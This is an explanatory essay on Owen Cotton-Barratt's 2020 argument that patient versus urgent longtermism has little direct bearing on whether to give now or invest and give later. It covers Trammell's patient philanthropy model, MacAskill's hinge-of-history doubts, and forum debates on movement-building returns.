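# Owen Cotton-Barratt on patient and urgent longtermism and when to give

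## The debate in 2020: three meanings of patience

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists with money to give must decide whether to give it this year or invest it and give a larger sum later. In 2020 some of them accepted "patient longtermism", roughly the belief that the critical moments for the long-run future lie further off, and concluded that they should save their money. On 9 December Owen Cotton-Barratt (2020) replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*. He argued that the conclusion does not follow, chiefly because much longtermist giving is itself a form of investment.

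The inference was tempting partly because the word "patient" had three uses at the time. For Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a patient donor has little or no pure time preference, meaning little or no tendency to value a benefit less just because it comes later. For Benjamin Todd, then chief executive of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, patient longtermism was the belief that the present is not unusually critical and that the key moments probably lie further off. Urgent longtermists, by contrast, believe that critical junctures will come within the next few decades. Many readers took patience to mean the policy of saving now to give later. A donor can be patient in one sense but not the others. For example, a donor may weigh all generations equally and still believe that the decisive moment is next year, in which case saving for a century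 would be disastrous because the money would come too late.

### Trammell's argument for investing

Trammell argued from patience as an attitude to patience as a policy. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) asked how quickly a patient donor should spend when other funders are less patient. The core of the answer is that market rates of return include compensation for waiting. Most investors would rather enjoy something this year than enjoy it equally next year, so they put off consumption only if they are paid to. A donor who does not mind waiting receives the same compensation. An early post, *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP means "rates of pure time preference"), already contains this reasoning.

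A podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), gives a more tangible example using land prices. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright. Someone who buys the land and sells the lease therefore ends up paying about 10% of the purchase price for all use of the land after the first century.

Economists usually express the link between returns and impatience with the Ramsey formula, which bears the name of the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has surveyed it, along with the arguments for and against a positive rate of pure time preference. In its simplest form it reads:

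r = δ + ηg

- r is the real rate of return on investments, after inflation.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference of the people whose saving sets that return.
- η (eta) measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. At η = 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, someone twice as rich gets half as much out of an extra dollar.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

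An ordinary investor wants compensation for waiting for two reasons. The investor is impatient, which accounts for δ, and will be richer next year and so get less out of the same dollar, which accounts for ηg. Only the second reason applies to a donor without pure time preference, because richer beneficiaries also get less out of each dollar. So the donor needs a return of ηg to break even, and the market pays δ on top of that.

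For illustration, suppose δ is 1%, η is 1 and g is 2%, so the return r is 3%. The people the donor wants to help get 2% richer each year, so the cost of producing a given amount of welfare rises by 2% a year, and waiting gains the donor about 1% a year. Over a century, the fund grows about 20-fold and the cost of welfare about 7.4-fold, so the donor can produce about 2.7 times as much welfare as by giving today. If investors had no impatience, r would be 2% and waiting would gain nothing.

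In the interview, Trammell first pointed out that US shares had returned over 7% a year for a century. At that rate, money doubles about every decade and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred years. Trammell added that doing good might also get more expensive. This could matter a lot, since most of the 20-fold growth in the illustration goes on covering the higher cost.

The case for giving later is stronger when a patient donor funds the same public good as others who are mostly impatient. The impatient funders spend heavily in the early years and leave little for the later ones, so an extra dollar goes further later. Trammell found that the patient funder often does best to invest everything until it is rich enough to subsidise the others' future spending, and so bring about the spending schedule a patient funder would choose. The relative gain grows without limit as the patient funder's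 share of the money shrinks towards zero. In a later version, Trammell (2021), *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, patient funders invest everything for long periods in a variety of circumstances.

The gain is real only if the return includes a payment for impatience and patient money is still a small part of what goes to the beneficiaries. The fund must also survive and stay in the hands of people with the same goals. In the illustration, an added 1% yearly risk of confiscation or value drift, beyond the risks for which the market already compensates investors, would cancel the advantage. Finally, the cost of doing good must rise more slowly than the fund. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, described a case in which it rises faster. A fund earning 7% grows 868-fold in a century, but if the poorest countries become as rich as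 the United States is now, the cost of saving a life could go from at most $5,500 to $7.5 million, a rise of more than 1,300-fold. Trammell answered that the argument implies only that there is probably some future date, not necessarily a hundred years away, when giving would be better than giving now.

Bouchard also objected that poor recipients could invest the money themselves and would end up with just as much as if a foundation had invested it for them. If they spend it instead, they presumably have good reason to. Trammell replied that people discount their own future and care imperfectly about later generations, so a donor who wants what is best for recipients and their descendants should be more patient than the recipients would like. The remaining disagreement is about whose judgement should count, which estimates of interest rates can't settle.

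Cotton-Barratt tentatively accepted Trammell's conclusion for global poverty, and described the paper as applying its framework there. The abstract makes a broader claim, that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances, whether they aim at near-term welfare or at the value of the long term. But the Ramsey illustration is a poor guide for the long term, because the cost of lowering the risk of human extinction need not rise as incomes do. It matters more whether the opportunities to lower that risk are getting better or worse. Trammell's model has a separate term for this, a scale factor for how much good a given sum can do at a given time. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the same institute, had focused on that factor.

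### MacAskill's doubts about the hinge of history

The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that "We live during the hinge of history" and that humanity would be safe once it had survived the next few centuries. MacAskill first questioned the claim in a September 2019 Forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and then in a working paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020). He criticised two views of the present. One is that people now have the technology to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. The other is that an invention will soon arrive, most likely artificial intelligence beyond the human level, that will let whoever controls it fix civilisation's values permanently.

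MacAskill defined how influential a time is by the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. Because expected good depends on what people know, a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future, but had no way of knowing it, did not live at an influential time.

The main argument against the hinge claim starts from base rates. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a randomly placed person has a one in a hundred million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that probability to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Statisticians already treat a factor of 100 as decisive, and the case for living at the hinge consists of informal arguments about future events. MacAskill also found the claim "fishy". When a pack of cards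 is dealt in perfect order, the better explanation is that nobody shuffled it, and someone who seems to be living at the most important moment ever should similarly suspect a mistake in the reasoning.

He also argued that an educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the long-run future would have done better to pass resources on to the present than to act at the time, because that person would not have known about most of the risks and could have done little to reduce them. Knowledge has grown since then and will probably keep growing, so people today are in the same position relative to their successors.

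The base-rate argument is weaker than it looks for a donor, who need only compare the present with times that the money can reach. MacAskill granted this. He offered a version of the hinge claim limited to the next thousand years and conceded that it is much more plausible at the outset, though he still thought it unlikely. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticised both arguments and also found unresolved ambiguities in the definition of influence.

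In 2019 MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, called those numbers very unstable, and declined to draw any immediate conclusion about how to act. He went further in the working paper, where he used doubt that the present is the hinge of history as part of an argument that impartial altruists should generally invest. At a real return of 5%, resources grow 17,000-fold in 200 years, and only an unusually influential present would justify forgoing that growth. A footnote widens "investment" to include time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists, but a reader who missed it could easily take the argument as advice about financial investment alone.

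### How the belief turned into a policy

In August 2020, Todd described a school of thought in 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* that takes longtermism seriously but denies that people today face an unusually urgent threat or opportunity. He listed three sources for it: MacAskill on the hinge of history, Trammell on saving, and Ben Garfinkel's criticisms of the best-known argument that AI is an urgent danger. According to the article, patient longtermists should favour researching global priorities, building a movement that grows steadily and lasts, saving money for future longtermists, and gaining "career capital", meaning the skills and connections that let a person do more later.

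Saving was one of four recommendations, but it was the one for which an institution was being set up. Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that the resulting fund had $1 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and a goal of $100 million. Trammell sat on its management committee.

According to the copy of the article that Todd posted on the Forum, patient longtermists also think "we should spend much less" on today's most pressing problems than urgent longtermists do. The text now on the 80,000 Hours site replaces that sentence with the points that work on present problems can itself help to build a movement, and that it is "not even obvious" that patient longtermists would want much less of it.

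On 1 September, Todd put figures on the difference in a podcast conversation with a colleague, *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). Todd said that even the keenest patient longtermists would spend something on object-level work, which aims to do good directly rather than build up resources, but that they might spend half a percent of the portfolio where others would spend 4%. Cotton-Barratt quoted this remark as an example of assuming that patience favours saving.

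Percentages of this kind are natural in models like Trammell's. Under a spending rule that Michael Dickens used in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, a donor with η = 1 should spend a share of the portfolio each year equal to the donor's own discount rate. For someone without pure time preference, that rate reflects only things like the risk of losing the money. A belief that the hinge is near works like a higher discount rate, but Todd's other examples in the podcast show that it changes the answer a great deal only if the critical period is the next decade, and barely if it is the next century. If the next hundred years are unusually influential, a donor might give a couple of percent a year, and a patient longtermist perhaps one percentage point less. If the next ten years are, the figure is more like 10%.

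The interview with Trammell had also mixed belief and policy. Its introduction gives investment returns and growing knowledge as reasons to wait, then offers as "a third reason" the low odds that the present is the most critical point in history. Cotton-Barratt attacked the inference from that third reason alone to the conclusion that we should wait.

Michael Aird sorted out the tangle in a comment under Cotton-Barratt's post, and counted three confusions:

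- People, Aird included, had used "patient philanthropy" for the conclusion that donors should invest and give later, whereas Trammell had used "patient" for a starting assumption, low or zero pure time preference.
- Todd's "patient longtermism" had no clear definition. By Aird's reading, the August article begins with the belief that the present is not especially influential, switches to the policy of saving, and then means both.
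- People had heard "investing" as financial investing only, although Trammell had explicitly included fundraising and some kinds of movement building.

Todd replied that he had meant to define the term by "when you think the hinges are". He noted that pure time preference would not separate the two camps, since urgent longtermists have no pure time preference either. He expected views about the date of the hinges to usually correspond to views about how much to spend, but allowed for exceptions, such as when uncertainty favours investing even though influence is declining. Aird doubted that the date was even the main factor, and pointed to rates of return, value drift and how steeply the returns to direct work diminish. Someone who expects influence to rise might still spend now, for fear that whoever inherits the money will use it badly.

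Todd's clarification removes saving from the definition of patient longtermism, so anyone who thinks we should save because the most pivotal times are still to come has to argue for that step. Cotton-Barratt's post names Trammell and Todd as people whose work made the step look easy. It doesn't mention MacAskill, and his doubts enter only through Todd's term. The post conflicts with MacAskill's paper less than one might expect, because someone who counts recruiting altruists as investment can agree both that patient longtermists should invest and that they should give money away this year.

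## Cotton-Barratt's argument, premise by premise

Cotton-Barratt found the step from patience to saving understandable, partly because "patient" and "invest" seem to belong together in ordinary speech, as do "urgent" and "spend". His reply comes down to four premises, the last of which draws on the other three:

1. The case for patience favours whatever leaves more resources available later.
2. Most current longtermist giving is meant to do that. It pays for research, career development, books, websites and community building. The donor ends up with less money, but the longtermist community as a whole hopes to end up with more resources.
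3. The best of this work earns more than the stock market.
4. So the choice between giving and saving depends mainly on whether the best opportunities still open are good investments, which is an empirical matter.

Premise 1 doesn't specify what form the resources take. Suppose a donor gives $10,000 to train a researcher, who later does work the donor would gladly have paid $50,000 for. The donor has less money, but the cause is better off than if the $10,000 had doubled in shares. Cotton-Barratt counted three kinds of return: money, people willing to act on longtermist principles, and wider sympathy or influence for the ideas. Supporters of saving also recognised such returns. *The case for investing to give later*, a 2020 Forum post, excluded "investment-like" giving from its estimate of the gains from financial investment, but acknowledged that such giving might compete with it.

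Some giving helps less directly, by creating better things to invest in later. Cotton-Barratt's example was the Research Scholars Programme, which he ran at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that August, Cotton-Barratt (2020) described it as a two-year programme that gives junior researchers space to explore. He said it aimed mainly at effects about 40 years away, and secondarily at effects about 15 years away. So he had a professional stake in premise 2, which he disclosed in the post.

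To support premise 3, he pointed to the previous twenty years, when he thought longtermism had "vastly outperformed the stock market" in gathering resources. Even if he is right, this is a claim about past work as a whole, while premise 4 is about the next donation.

The post contains no formula, but the test it proposes for a patient donor is easy to write down. Let m be the value, T years from now, of everything that a gift of $1 brings back to the donor's goals, and let r be the yearly return on financial investments. The donor should give if

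m > (1 + r)^T

To beat investing at a return of 7% a year, a gift has to bring back more than $3.87 per dollar within 20 years. The date of the critical junctures matters only indirectly, by affecting which returns the donor values and how long the donor can wait for them.

Cotton-Barratt concluded only that there is "no direct implication" that patient longtermists should be less willing to spend now than urgent ones. He also thought that the timescale a donor wants to influence matters a great deal for what to fund, and so indirectly affects when to give. Someone who accepts all four premises could still conclude that patient donors should usually save more, but would have to examine the available opportunities first.

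### How each view can favour either policy

A patient longtermist has reason to give now if some projects return a great deal but take decades to do it. Cotton-Barratt listed several candidates:

- better voting systems and other broad improvements to how societies govern themselves
- education that makes people more likely to hold sensible views and take long-term welfare seriously
- better political discourse
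- making common sense of the principles of longtermism and of effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has
- stronger social norms against corruption.

He guessed that such projects might return 10 times the resources in 20 years, 100 times in 40 years or 1,000 times in 60 years. All three figures amount to the same growth rate, about 12.2% a year, because every further 20 years multiplies the total by ten. He also imagined a financial investment that pays out 100,000 times the stake after a century, which again works out at 12.2% a year. For comparison, here is what the same money would become at 7%, the long-run return on US shares that Trammell had cited:

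| Years | Growth at 12.2% a year | Growth at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 40 | 100-fold | 15-fold |
| 60 | 1,000-fold | 58-fold |
| 100 | 100,000-fold | 868-fold |

A difference of about five percentage points leaves the patient donor with 115 times as much after a century. But Cotton-Barratt offered the multiples as plausible guesses and gave no data for them. Even after the 20 years, it would be hard to check whether a campaign for voting reform had returned ten times its cost to longtermist goals.

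An urgent longtermist has less use for such projects, because the money may be unavailable when it would do the most good. Suppose a donor puts $1 million into a project that will return $10 million in year 20 and nothing before then, and a critical juncture arrives in year 15. In shares growing at 7% a year, the money would have reached about $2.8 million by then, and the donor could sell them within days. The donor couldn't sell a stake in an unfinished project such as a voting reform. Shares are therefore the better choice if a dollar at the juncture does more than about 3.6 times as much good as a dollar five years later. A donor who expects no juncture this century can wait for the $10 million.

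Cotton-Barratt said that a lock-up hurts only if fantastic opportunities arise that need cash quickly and that other funders won't fully cover. If a large foundation were ready to fund all of them, even an urgent donor could reasonably tie money up for decades.

Other projects appeal more to urgent donors. Work that prepares for a particular risk, such as an engineered pandemic, does most of its good if the danger comes soon. It also has some lasting side effects, because it leads more people to take global challenges seriously. For a patient longtermist, only the best of this work is a good investment. Cotton-Barratt compared funding projects slightly below that standard to impact investing, in which an investor accepts a lower return to do something valuable sooner. Funding projects that bring back hardly any resources is closer to plain spending.

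Cotton-Barratt's example of nearly pure spending was a gift to an AI company. The donor thinks a less competitive race to build AI would be safer, so he gives money to the leading company to widen its lead. If the plan works, it changes the race but leaves the longtermist community with less money and no more people, knowledge or goodwill than before. Cotton-Barratt called the example "slightly cartoon" and added that the donor must expect the company's greater influence to be neither good nor bad for the wider culture. Otherwise the gift would also gain the community some influence, or do further damage that the donor would have to count. Most projects have cultural side effects, so he thought pure spending was probably rare.

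Urgent longtermists can also have reason to save. In a comment on the post, Trammell pointed out that someone who expects critical junctures in a few decades might invest now to have more to spend when they arrive. Investing for thirty years before giving is unusual, at least for small donors, but it fits the definition of urgent longtermism. At 7% a year, the money would grow 7.6-fold in that time. Trammell added that this donor need not be saving in case funds run short later. They might just think that 2020 offers few good ways to spend the money and that better ones will come later in the century.

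Cotton-Barratt agreed, but thought that non-financial investments that pay off before the juncture would mostly still do better. Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* is a more recent example of the urgent longtermist case for saving. In it, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss holding most philanthropic money until AI systems are rapidly speeding up AI research.

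People already took the combination of patience and saving for granted. *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* (Hoeijmakers, January 2020) described a fund that the charity was considering for its members, mostly entrepreneurs. The fund would keep contributions invested by default, possibly for centuries or millennia, and make a grant only when there was a strong case that the grant was better than investing. Cotton-Barratt's test is almost the same, but he started from a different default, expecting that a search would already turn up good grants.

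| | Give now | Save |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient longtermist** | Fund voting reform that may return ten times its cost in 20 years | Pay into a fund like the one Hoeijmakers described, which invests for centuries by default |
| **Urgent longtermist** | Fund preparation for an engineered pandemic that may come within a decade | Invest for a juncture expected in thirty years, as in Trammell's comment |

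One example in each cell is enough to refute a direct implication, but the examples don't show how often each combination is right. Patience might still favour saving in most realistic cases.

### The whole portfolio and the next donation

Cotton-Barratt thought that someone fully committed to patient longtermism who took charge of all the money in effective altruism would probably cut current spending, which seems to concede the case for saving. Among projects that help people today, this person would keep only the best long-term investments. They would also drop some of the work that appeals to urgent longtermists. They would expand other areas, but that growth would be unlikely to make up for the cuts over the next three years or so.

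It does not follow that a patient donor with a small sum should save it, as an invented budget helps to show. Suppose the community gives away $100 million a year. The patient manager judges that $40 million of this goes to work that beats investing in shares and $60 million to work that does not. The manager stops giving the $60 million. A search for neglected projects then finds room for another $20 million of work that beats shares, which is as much as organisations can absorb for now. Yearly giving falls from $100 million to $60 million, and the manager invests the other $40 million.

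Suppose a patient donor has $50,000 and no say over anyone else's money. The community will still give its $100 million, including the $60 million that this donor would like to stop. The donor can buy shares or pay for part of the $20 million of good work that nobody is funding, and the second option is better by the donor's own standards. So the donor can consistently believe that the community gives away far too much and that the next $50,000 should go out this year. The donor and the community disagree mostly about which projects deserve money, and saving the $50,000 would not resolve that disagreement.

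The result depends on the $20 million. If other funders had already paid for everything that beats shares, the donor should save. Cotton-Barratt therefore thought people should be especially keen to give when they have a good chance of finding opportunities that others miss.

Trammell's model can imply the opposite advice because its funders all pay for the same public good. In the invented budget, most of the money that the patient donor disapproves of goes to different projects, so the neglected ones remain as promising as before. Real causes fall between these two cases. An organisation that trains researchers, for example, may attract both patient and urgent donors.

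Todd's figures of 0.5% and 4% are also shares of the total. In a comment on the post, he added that a patient longtermist would probably spend more than an urgent one on building up resources and knowledge.

### Cotton-Barratt's own recommendation

Cotton-Barratt then began his own assessment of the opportunities available in 2020 by imagining the world in 2070. He was fairly optimistic that longtermism would have much more influence by then, and asked how much of its resources would be money that people had simply left in financial investments since 2020. He guessed that the share would be quite small, and that investments that don't return money to the investor would have contributed far more. He also thought that few people were working on such investments, so he expected that some good ones remained unfunded.

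This outcome would follow from his own growth figures. Over 50 years, money grows about 29-fold at 7% and about 316-fold at 12.2%. If longtermists had split their resources equally between the two in 2020, the shares, growing at 7%, would make up less than a tenth of the total in 2070.

But the share could also be small because longtermists put few resources into financial investments to begin with. If they put in only 5%, and everything grew at the same rate, those investments would still be only 5% of the total in 2070. The thought experiment also assumes that longtermism does well, in which case recruitment and persuasion are likely to have succeeded. Saved money might matter more if the movement shrinks. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that good investments remain unfunded, which Cotton-Barratt bases on his impression rather than a count of such investments.

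Cotton-Barratt was "moderately in favour" of patient longtermists giving now. He recommended the same to urgent longtermists, but with slightly more sympathy for saving, which reverses the usual assumption that patience goes with saving. He thought the community was perhaps already taking many of the best urgent opportunities, which would be a reason not to expand much faster, and he saw some value in keeping money in reserve for unexpected needs. He called both recommendations judgement calls on which people could reasonably disagree.

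He also did not want longtermists to give everything away within a year. Returns diminish, so the available opportunities would get much worse long before the money ran out. Good investments also take years to produce returns, and the community needs enough capital, together with new income, to fund the best opportunities that come up in the meantime. An individual donor who only occasionally finds good opportunities may want a reserve for the same reason.

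The hardest case for his advice is a donor who is learning quickly. Cotton-Barratt granted that someone who will be a much better judge of charities in three years could do better by waiting. But he often preferred letting a better-informed person decide, or entering a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who directs all of it. If 100 people put in $5,000 each, everyone has a 1% chance of directing $500,000. Each person still directs $5,000 on average, but only the winner has to do the research, and with $500,000 at stake it is worth spending weeks on it.

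A reader, Andy Schultz, raised a collective version of the same idea, asking why longtermists shouldn't invest for a few years until they understand the question better. Cotton-Barratt replied that similar opportunities might come up later, but that some of the easy gains available now might be lost for good. He was particularly keen on investments that would make later choices easier, such as small early experiments with different kinds of project and efforts to measure their returns. These give donors who would otherwise wait to learn more a reason to donate at least part of the money now, because they can't learn some of what they want to know unless someone funds the work.

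## When a donation counts as an investment

A gift can return more than the stock market and still be worth postponing. Max Daniel raised this objection in a comment under Cotton-Barratt's post, saying it had confused him at first, and then mostly answered it himself. A movement can outgrow the economy only for a limited time, because even if it came to control everything, it would then grow only as fast as everything else. Money given this year to spread longtermism therefore starts a period of fast growth that the same gift could have started next year. If it doesn't matter when the benefits arrive, starting earlier gains nothing, while a donor who waits a year earns a year of returns on shares first.

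Daniel adapted the objection from an older debate about poverty. Recipients of cash from the charity GiveDirectly buy things like iron roofs, which at first return far more than shares do, but no household can outgrow the economy forever. The roof seller buys new tools, the toolmaker pays taxes, and the gains eventually pass to ordinary people who earn average returns on them. Daniel thought the objection succeeds against treating early donations to these recipients as a good investment, although other considerations might still favour giving now.

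He thought it mostly fails for longtermism because, once the fast growth ends, new longtermists who share the donor's goals would put their resources into shares or something better. The donor still gets the market's returns, but after the fast growth instead of before it.

Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose a gift grows by 20% a year for ten years, after which the resources earn 5% a year in the market. The alternative is to invest the money at 5% for one year and then make the same gift. Each dollar becomes:

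| | Give now | Wait a year, then give |
|---|---|---|
| Year 30, resources stay with the donor's goals | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Year 30, resources disperse into an economy growing 3% a year | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Year 8, when a critical juncture arrives | 4.30 | 3.76 |
| Year 30, but fast growth ends in year 10 whenever the donor gives | 16.4 | 14.4 |

If the resources stay devoted to the donor's goals, both donors get ten years at 20% and twenty years at 5%, in a different order, and end up with the same amount. Yet the gift easily passes Cotton-Barratt's test, since a dollar left in shares for 30 years would have grown only 4.3-fold. The donor has to decide whether giving this year is better than giving next year, but the test shows only that giving is better than never giving.

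If the resources disperse, waiting is slightly better, because the donor gains a year of market returns they would otherwise miss. This assumes that shares keep growing faster than the economy, which one reader doubted. Michael Dickens replied that they should, because investors demand compensation for waiting and for risk, and because they generally spend their dividends instead of reinvesting them.

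The juncture in year 8 is a problem for Cotton-Barratt's argument. It cuts the fast growth short, so a donor who waited has an eighth less when the juncture arrives. A patient donor offered the same gift could wait a year without losing anything. So for opportunities that will still be there next year, expecting an early juncture favours giving now, much as people had assumed.

A patient donor needs some other reason to hurry, such as an opportunity that gets worse with time. If the fast growth ends in year 10 regardless of when the donor gives, each year of delay replaces a year of 20% growth with a year of 5% growth. Cotton-Barratt relied on a similar idea when he told Andy Schultz that some easy gains might be lost for good. Daniel imagined a case in which starting now eventually makes 10% of the world's population longtermist, while starting in 50 years makes only 5% longtermist. He added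 that starting later could also lead to a larger share.

### Whose goals the returns serve

Daniel's rebuttal works fully only if the returns can move between causes, and if whoever controls them uses them at least as well as the donor's future self would. He listed several kinds of growth that fall short:

- more AI safety researchers, if most of them would not switch to, say, climate change should that turn out to matter much more
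- more research results, unless they lead to something transferable, such as money in longtermists' hands
- more people who are roughly longtermist but prefer spending, and would not leave money in a fund for thousands of years even if that looked best
- more support for common-sense aims, if the best longtermist projects will turn out to be very strange
- anything that perishes faster than the donor's own money, such as research that people forget or recruits who lose interest.

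The more likely a donor is to change their mind about which cause matters most, the less a gift is worth to them if its benefits are tied to one cause. For a donor who is certain that AI will remain the priority, a researcher who will never leave the field is as good as one who might. For a donor who wants to keep options open for a century, the researcher who will never leave is a worse investment, because their work can't be redirected to another cause.

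Cotton-Barratt agreed with Daniel, saying that he hadn't been thinking about how wisely others would direct the returns when he wrote the post, and that this "might constitute a narrow target". He didn't know how narrow, and thought the answer could change which opportunities count as good investments. Daniel added that financial investments have to hit the same target, but that people had talked more about how those can miss it.

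Trammell had roughly estimated that risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had taken a cursory look at foundations and similar institutions of the past thousand years. Those that meant to last and had fairly well-defined values seemed to stray from those values, or lose their money, at a rate of about 0.5% a year. Family trusts did badly, and medieval religious orders that began with vows of poverty often had palaces 200 years later. Cotton-Barratt offered no comparable figure for social movements.

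Asya Bergal questioned what Daniel was measuring. Longtermists mostly want to change the direction of history, so if they ever controlled all resources, they would largely have won, and further financial returns would add little. Bergal would often accept lower absolute returns to get a larger share of the world's resources sooner. By that standard, giving now is better even if the two donors end up equal in year 30, because the early gift is ahead for the first ten years. Bergal also thought that committed people were easier to redeploy than money, at least in the short run, because they can earn money or do the work themselves, while longtermists in 2020 were having trouble turning money into work.

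### Recruits, research and the word "investment"

Trammell counted fundraising and some movement building as investment, but he had reservations about recruitment. Recruits might be passionate about the cause and spend everything next year, which would add to its budget but not its savings. Recruitment also mostly diverts existing resources, whereas money invested in a company can help build a factory. The people easiest to recruit would probably have done something similar anyway. If a recruit gives $10,000 a year but would have given $6,000 to comparable work without joining, the gain is $4,000. Trammell suspected that people overestimate the returns to recruitment, though he hadn't looked at detailed numbers.

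He was also "a little wary of just calling everything investment". Research works like an investment if it improves all later work by some percentage, and even then it has to beat the interest rate. Suppose a question takes 20 years to answer, and the answer affects only how a fund spends its money in a hundred years. The fund can start the research in year 80, when it can afford much more of it. Research that could change when the fund should spend is an exception, because its findings are useful only if they come in time. Trammell admitted to Wiblin and colleagues that he had not done this calculation for his own research.

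Cotton-Barratt had a general reason to expect high returns from spreading ideas. Many people have money and want more of it, so competition keeps financial returns down. But capital does not move freely between worldviews. A Marxist or a Baptist will not fund longtermist outreach just because it is an effective way to create new longtermists, so an excellent opportunity can stay open for years. He granted that worldviews compete for a roughly fixed number of adherents, but thought longtermism was close to the truth and would therefore gain, on average, when people heard the arguments and reflected on them.

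Supporters of most worldviews believe that reflection would win people over to their own, though Cotton-Barratt added that if reflection didn't win people over to longtermism, the view might be getting something wrong. The lack of competition also allows very bad opportunities to persist alongside very good ones, because donors have no market price to help them tell the two apart.

In reply to the post, Todd divided the uses of resources into three: object-level spending, "meta" spending that increases the resources and knowledge of people with the same goals, and investment in financial assets or career capital. He said that his figures of 0.5% and 4% had covered only object-level spending, and that he should have been clearer. He also doubted that object-level work usually builds a movement as effectively as deliberate movement building does. A patient portfolio could therefore still look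 quite different from an urgent one.

Cotton-Barratt thought the lines between Todd's three categories were too blurry to assign percentages to each. If Alice pays for a PhD from her savings to build career capital, that is investment under Todd's scheme, but if someone else gives her a scholarship for the same reason, it might be meta spending. A programme that brings young people into a neglected field sounds like meta spending, but it may be a poor long-term investment if they never learn why the field matters. Cotton-Barratt preferred to score every activity twice, once as an investment in the longtermist community and once for its progress on other goals. Todd accepted this and said he should have called his categories goals.

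### Models of a growing movement

Cotton-Barratt (2015) had earlier called it obvious, in *How valuable is movement growth?*, that movement building cannot always be better than direct work. Bergal built a simple model of when movement building should come first. The aim in the model is to have as many longtermists as possible at some critical date. Each year, the existing longtermists make more people open to their ideas, in proportion to how many longtermists there are. Money can be invested at a market return or spent on converting these people at a fixed cost each, but it can't be used to convert anyone who is not yet open.

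Suppose there are 100 longtermists, and every ten of them make one more person open to longtermism each year. If they save for ten years and then convert everyone they can, they find 100 open people and end up with 200 longtermists. If they convert people every year, their number grows by 10% a year and reaches about 259. The savers have more money left but nobody left to convert with it. Even in the model, a large part of the money should often stay invested, so Bergal did not conclude that the next dollar should go to recruitment.

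A more general model came from Sempere and Trammell (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*. It tracks a movement's capital and its labour. Capital can earn a return r, or pay for direct work or recruitment. Members can do direct work, recruit others or, in one version, earn money to donate, and in that version the movement can also hire outsiders. A fixed percentage of members leave or die each year, while the productivity of labour grows at a rate γ (gamma). The movement counts as patient if

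δ < r − γη

Here δ includes any pure time preference plus the yearly risks of confiscation, value drift and existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. As in the Ramsey formula, η measures how quickly extra benefits lose value. If r is 5%, γ is 2% and η is 1, the threshold is 3%. A movement with no pure time preference that faces only Trammell's 0.5% yearly risk of drift has a δ of 0.5%, so it is patient. If it also believes there is a 3% yearly risk of catastrophe, its δ rises to 3.5% and the model counts it as "impatient".

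A patient movement's membership eventually settles at a constant size. Sempere stressed that this result assumes very steeply diminishing returns to recruitment. If 10% of members leave each year and the movement can never recruit more than 1,000 a year, it can't stay above 10,000 members. Spending on recruitment and spending on direct work both keep growing, but at different rates, so one of them eventually takes nearly all the money. If recruitment does, most of the budget goes on finding members to do the work, a state that Sempere and Trammell called "Ponzi-esque". They also tentatively concluded that members should eventually stop taking jobs just to earn money for donations. Trammell had defended such jobs in the 2020 interview as a way to save for times when money would be scarce again, but the model persuaded him that this particular argument was wrong.

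*Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, an unfinished draft by Sempere (2021), comes closer to advice about the next donation. Sempere suggests that a movement should fund its own growth until the return falls to that of capital. If capital earns 6% and movement building starts at 10%, the movement should keep spending on growth until the return from it is just above 6%. The sum this takes does not depend on how rich the movement is. A rich movement can cover it and invest much of the rest, while a poor one that can't borrow should put nearly everything into growth at first. Sempere offered this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, a patient donor needs to know how much of that sum others have already paid.

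Sempere and Trammell's model leaves out research that makes later work more effective and spending that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe. Longtermists mainly fund these two things, among others, so the model can't be used to judge whether a typical longtermist grant beats saving. Dickens pointed out that the model also allows for members leaving but not for losing capital. Trammell answered that a loss rate for capital would lower r, which makes it more likely that the movement counts as impatient. He understood that much of the enthusiasm for very large projects at the time came from a fear that otherwise "some of the money will wander off". In the same discussion, in November 2021, Todd warned that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX could easily lose 90% of its value.

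### Whether longtermism outperformed the stock market

Cotton-Barratt's claim covered the twenty years to 2020. Global shares returned 3.5% a year after inflation in the 25 years to 2024, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *stocks have far outperformed over the past 125 years*, and at that rate money only doubles in twenty years. A movement that starts from almost nothing can easily grow faster than that, so its growth once it already had billions matters more to a donor.

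In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from about $10 billion in 2015. He stressed that the figures were very rough. They cover all causes, though he had the impression that longtermist funds had grown faster than those for global health. He put the growth at 37% a year over five years, but it is about 29% a year if spread over six.

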